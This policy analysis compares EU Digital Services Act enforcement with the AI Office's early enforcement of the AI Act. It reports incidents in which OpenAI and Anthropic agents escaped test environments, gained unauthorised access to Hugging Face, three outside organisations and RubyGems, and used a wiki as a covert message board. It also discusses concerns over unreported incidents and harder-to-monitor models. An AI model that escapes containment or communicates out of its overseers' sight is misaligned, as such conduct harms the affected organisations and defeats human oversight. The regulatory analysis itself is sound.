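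The General Court judgments that Meta and TikTok won in September 2025 concerned their 2023 fees. The court considered the method for counting users an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The judges did not object to the fee itself and temporarily kept the annulled decisions in effect so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

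The Commission appealed both judgments, according to Peers. TikTok, Meta and Google challenged their fees for 2024, and all of these cases were still pending in December 2025. The sums are small for such companies, but the litigation takes up Commission lawyers' time.

The AI Act has no supervisory fee, so the EU budget pays for the AI Office. The Commission proposed to fund the new posts for AI systems from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which finances digital technology in the EU. The AI Office has €46.5 million in funding, according to Transformer, which cites the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The UK institute started with more than twice as much, £100 million.

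Without a fee from the companies it supervises, the Office does not automatically get more money when its work increases. Its budget has to compete with other EU spending, even when those companies are growing quickly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that staff and budget limits had hampered enforcement of the AI Act.

But the DSA formula would not work well for AI models. It splits the bill according to number of users, but a model can pose systemic risks before it has any users. Its cap depends on profit, so a developer still losing money would pay nothing, however capable its models. A fee based on turnover or on the number of models with systemic risk would work better. EU legislators would have to amend the AI Act to introduce such a fee, and the General Court's judgments show why the calculation method should be set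 in the right kind of legal act from the start.

### Has US pressure changed DSA enforcement?

The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so it bargains with the US government while fining American technology companies. In the 2025 trade talks, US negotiators called the DSA a "non-tariff barrier", according to CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). The EU said its digital rules were not up for negotiation, but the US disputed this. CFG found it worrying that the Commission had retreated on company sustainability rules after similar pressure.

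The best evidence of political caution is how the Commission presented its fine on X. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026), who runs the campaign group EU DisinfoLab, describes a press release on a Friday afternoon and a briefing five days later. Neither the Commission's president nor Virkkunen appeared in public to announce the first fine under the law. The Commission later declined to say whether X had paid or provided a financial guarantee.

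EU DisinfoLab also asked for the text of the decision. The Commission replied that publishing it could make companies less willing to cooperate. Alaphilippe takes this as a sign of fear, but the Commission's usual secrecy could also explain the refusal. He considers the decision itself diligent and well prepared, so his evidence suggests only that the Commission was timid about publicising it.

It is harder to tell whether pressure delayed or reduced any penalty. The 17 months between the preliminary findings against X and its fine included Donald Trump's return to office and the trade talks. The Commission moved faster from preliminary findings to a fine for Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese-owned, and those two account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines. These figures are consistent with leniency toward American companies.

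The figures have other explanations, though. The cases involved different breaches, and X's was the first to reach a fine. Chinese ownership did not speed up the case on TikTok's feed, which took slightly longer to reach preliminary findings than the one on Meta's scam advertisements. The Commission also fined X after the US had complained about the law, and it has since issued new findings against Meta. The public record shows pressure and cautious communication, but not that the Commission changed a decision because of US pressure.

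The AI Office could face stronger pressure, because many leading model providers are American and governments treat AI as a strategic technology. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times investigation, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September 2026 whether to step up regulation, given the harm it might do to Europe if other countries did not follow. Virkkunen said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

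### Should an independent agency take over?

The AI Office also has a conflict of interest because it promotes European AI. The European Commission says the Office is working on a Frontier AI Initiative, following an expert forum that included European developers and investors. An official who wants a European company to catch up with OpenAI may be reluctant to impose costs on it, and American companies could suspect bias if the Office fined only them.

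Companies also had good access to the Office while it organised the Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, found that model providers had dedicated workshops and that nearly half the organisations invited were US companies. Some 350 organisations representing civil society, academics and European businesses had more limited access, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The arrangement gave the supervised companies more influence over the code than their critics had, although regulators need to learn from developers how models work.

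An independent agency could separate enforcement from trade policy and industrial promotion. The European Securities and Markets Authority is a precedent in finance. It directly supervises credit rating agencies, fines them and charges them fees. An AI agency could also have its own income and perhaps more freedom in hiring. EU law requires national authorities that supervise AI systems to be independent. The AI Office has the powers of such an authority over the systems it supervises, but the Commission told member states in December 2025 that these independence requirements do not apply to the Office.

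In the same slides, the Commission rejected the need for an agency. It said it already enforces competition law and other digital laws, and that keeping the AI Office alongside the DSA teams makes cooperation easier. Cooperation matters more now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, because both the AI Office and the DSA teams supervise OpenAI. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface recommends that they connect their risk assessments and develop a shared way of classifying risks, which would be harder across two institutions.

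The Commission's argument is stronger on cooperation than on independence. Its record in competition law shows that a political body can fine powerful companies, but the AI Office is unusual in how far it combines enforcement with promotion of the same industry. Still, creating a separate agency would require new legislation, and EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can give one. Moving the Office's few specialists during its first cases would also cause delays. The Commission could reduce the conflict between enforcement and promotion sooner by moving the promotional units out of the AI Office and publishing its enforcement decisions promptly, though commissioners would still have the final say on fines.

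## What has the AI Office done so far, and which platform lessons fit it?

As of 6 December 2026, the AI Office had not announced formal proceedings against any model provider. In the four months since its powers began, it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. It had put the most pressing ones to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organisations' systems during tests.

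### The year before the powers began

Between August 2025 and August 2026, model providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce, so the AI Office relied on cooperation. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". But *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of their training data. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

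Large providers had little reason to hurry. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that answering requests and giving access to models would become mandatory only in August 2026. Very large platforms had no such year-long delay. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Digital Services Act observations from the first year of digital services regulation* (2024) dates the Commission's first monitoring actions to September 2023, within weeks of the platforms' extra duties taking effect.

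### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Other sources give later dates, probably because they refer to later announcements. Virkkunen discussed the requests in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them.

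The requests had two strands. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

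The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the training data summary and developers that had ignored informal questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests in August. The Commission would not say whether either company was on the list of recipients (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

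### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

The Commission's public tone hardened in September. On 7 September, it confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which the company's agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Four days later, Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. By then, according to Cornelißen,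 the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

On 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

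The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as responding that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

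If the Commission opens proceedings in December or January, it will be four to six months after its enforcement powers began. Under the DSA, it opened the case against X less than four months after the platforms' extra duties began. The AI Office would therefore be moving at roughly the same pace, though the duties it enforces had already applied for a year when its powers began.

### Does the AI Act cover an escape during testing?

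Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before a company places it on the market. This exemption could defeat a case over the summer's incidents.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, based on the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He argued that legislators never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and it has not supplied an escaped agent to anyone.

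A Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act "in the testing phase", but considers the Act enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison supports the policy case well, but the legal case is weaker. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market, and a model can affect the market without being placed on it. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accident very well.

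The Commission may have a better argument under the systemic-risk duties. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers must also notify the AI Office when they expect a model still in training to cross the systemic-risk threshold. Bloomberg's sources seem to have had a similar argument in mind when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

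Given these provisions, Scannell's "very clearly" seems too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic could still argue that the duties do not cover a model that had not been released at the time, and no court has decided the question.

An effect-based rule would also be odd because the same containment failure would fall under the AI Office's authority if it affected a company in Paris, but perhaps not if it affected one in Chicago. This may be why the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU. A rule based on the provider's risk assessment would also cover near misses.

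### How the record compares with the platform lessons

Before the AI Office's powers began, Christoph recommended that it use information requests early and routinely. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies within a month. The Commission took almost five months to send a round of DSA requests to 17 companies (Reuters, *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta*, 2024).

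Christoph suggested that the AI Office routinely ask every signatory of the Code of Practice to show how it was meeting its commitments, so that the Office could spot gaps early. Instead, the Office excused some companies from its requests because they were already talking to it. That saved work for a small team, but the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily proved inadequate, and the Office had to ask again.

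Christoph also wants the AI Office to treat signatories of the code visibly better than other providers, to give companies like Meta a reason to sign. It has not visibly done so yet. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received its first requests, and the two under the closest scrutiny, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving one of Meta's models, but the reports of the October and November questions name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The seriousness of an incident should matter more than whether the provider signed, but the Office could still give signatories lighter routine checks and say so publicly.

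Christoph also recommends binding commitments, provided that the AI Office uses them early and openly. The Office has not announced any. The summer's incidents look like suitable cases, because the AI Act allows binding commitments on systemic risk and the companies have an interest in fixing their test environments. The DSA record suggests caution about what companies commit to. TikTok's promise to withdraw its rewards programme was easy to check, whereas a promise to contain agents better would mean little without agreed tests and outside access.

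The case for publishing decisions comes mainly from DSA enforcement. Fabbri criticised the secrecy of the decision against X, and Christoph thinks platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission published preliminary findings. The AI Office has no decisions to publish yet, and it has not published its requests. Much of what the public knows about those requests comes from journalists and anonymous officials.

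Secrecy is easier to justify here than in a case about blue ticks, because details of how a model escaped could help attackers. The Commission could still publish its interpretation of the testing exemption, since every provider needs to know it and publishing it would reveal nothing about anyone's security.

According to Uuk, an open letter from three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asks EU leaders to make sure that the Commission follows up its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The Office has moved fairly quickly through the early steps, from voluntary documents to formal requests, further questions and possible proceedings, but it has not announced an evaluation of its own under Article 92. Since it found the voluntary documents insufficient, its assessment of the latest replies will be a good test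 of whether it is willing to go further.

### Much of the risk arises out of sight

Users and researchers can see a lot of what a platform does. Officials could count the clicks needed to find out what X's blue tick meant, and a testing organisation could buy chargers from Temu. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but they cannot see a developer's internal tests, its unreleased models or the security around its model weights.

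In November, the Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. According to Bot Mutiny, the scientific panel's experts are concerned that many go unreported. Outsiders sometimes find them. In September, researchers described an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, but the attack had taken place in May. Outsiders would find it much harder to discover an incident that never left the company's own computers.

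Model access under Article 92 is the Commission's main answer to this problem. The AI Office also seems to be preparing to work more closely with companies, since one of its registration forms advertises a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. But officials won't discover unknown incidents through access to a model's weights, and the safety unit has only about 40 people to do the testing.

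Incident reporting could help officials decide where to look, but it relies on the company to recognise a serious incident and report it promptly. The open letter similarly complains that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues more generally that more documentation from a process the provider controls is not the same as independent verification.

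Employees may be more important sources of information in model cases than in platform cases. The European Commission has set up a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers, and a separate channel for companies that build on their models. The public complaint tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as chatbots, not the models themselves.

### Rare harms and fast-changing models

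Many platform harms recur every day. A decision against scam advertisements is useful even after 31 months, because the scams are still running and the Commission can measure whether they decline. The most serious harms from AI models, such as a major cyberattack or an agent that nobody can stop, may happen once, with little warning. A fine two years later could deter other companies but would not undo the damage.

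But some AI harms resemble ordinary platform harms. Grok, for example, produced abusive images at scale, day after day. Milder incidents may also precede severe accidents, and the summer's incidents could be examples. If companies report such cases quickly, the AI Office can act on them instead of waiting for a disaster.

The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is the strongest reply, because it can prevent harm instead of punishing it. It works best for a model that a company runs on its own servers and offers in the EU. If the company has published the weights, a recall can't reach the copies people already have. Withdrawal from the EU market would also do little about a model being tested in California, because the company could keep using it internally. The summer's escapes happened during that kind of internal use.

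Models also change faster than DSA cases close. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR measures their length by how long a skilled person would need. It counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

The case against X took 24 months from opening to fine. At one doubling every 3.6 months, task length would double about 6.7 times in that period, a roughly hundredfold increase. The table applies the same calculation to other DSA cases.

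| Step in a DSA case | Months from opening | Doublings | Increase in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite: commitments | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2 times |
| X: preliminary findings | 7 | 1.9 | 4 times |
| Temu: first fine | 19 | 5.3 | 39 times |
| X: fine | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Meta scam advertisements: preliminary findings | 31 | 8.6 | 390 times |

Suppose the best models can handle a 20-hour task when a case opens. If the trend holds, 24 months later they could handle a 2,000-hour task, which is about a year of full-time work. The trend could slow, and a model that can handle tasks a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous. But the model under investigation would almost certainly be obsolete by the time of the decision.

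The Commission can partly avoid this problem by investigating a company's practices instead of one model. A decision on how OpenAI isolates its tests, or how Anthropic assesses the risk of escape, could also cover models built after the case began, and so could binding commitments. For urgent risks, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, though a court could strike down that power.

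But cases about practices, such as the one on Temu's risk mitigation, tend to be slow. A narrower case, such as one over a late incident report or a missing risk assessment, would probably finish sooner, and the Commission could bring it while still investigating wider safety practices.
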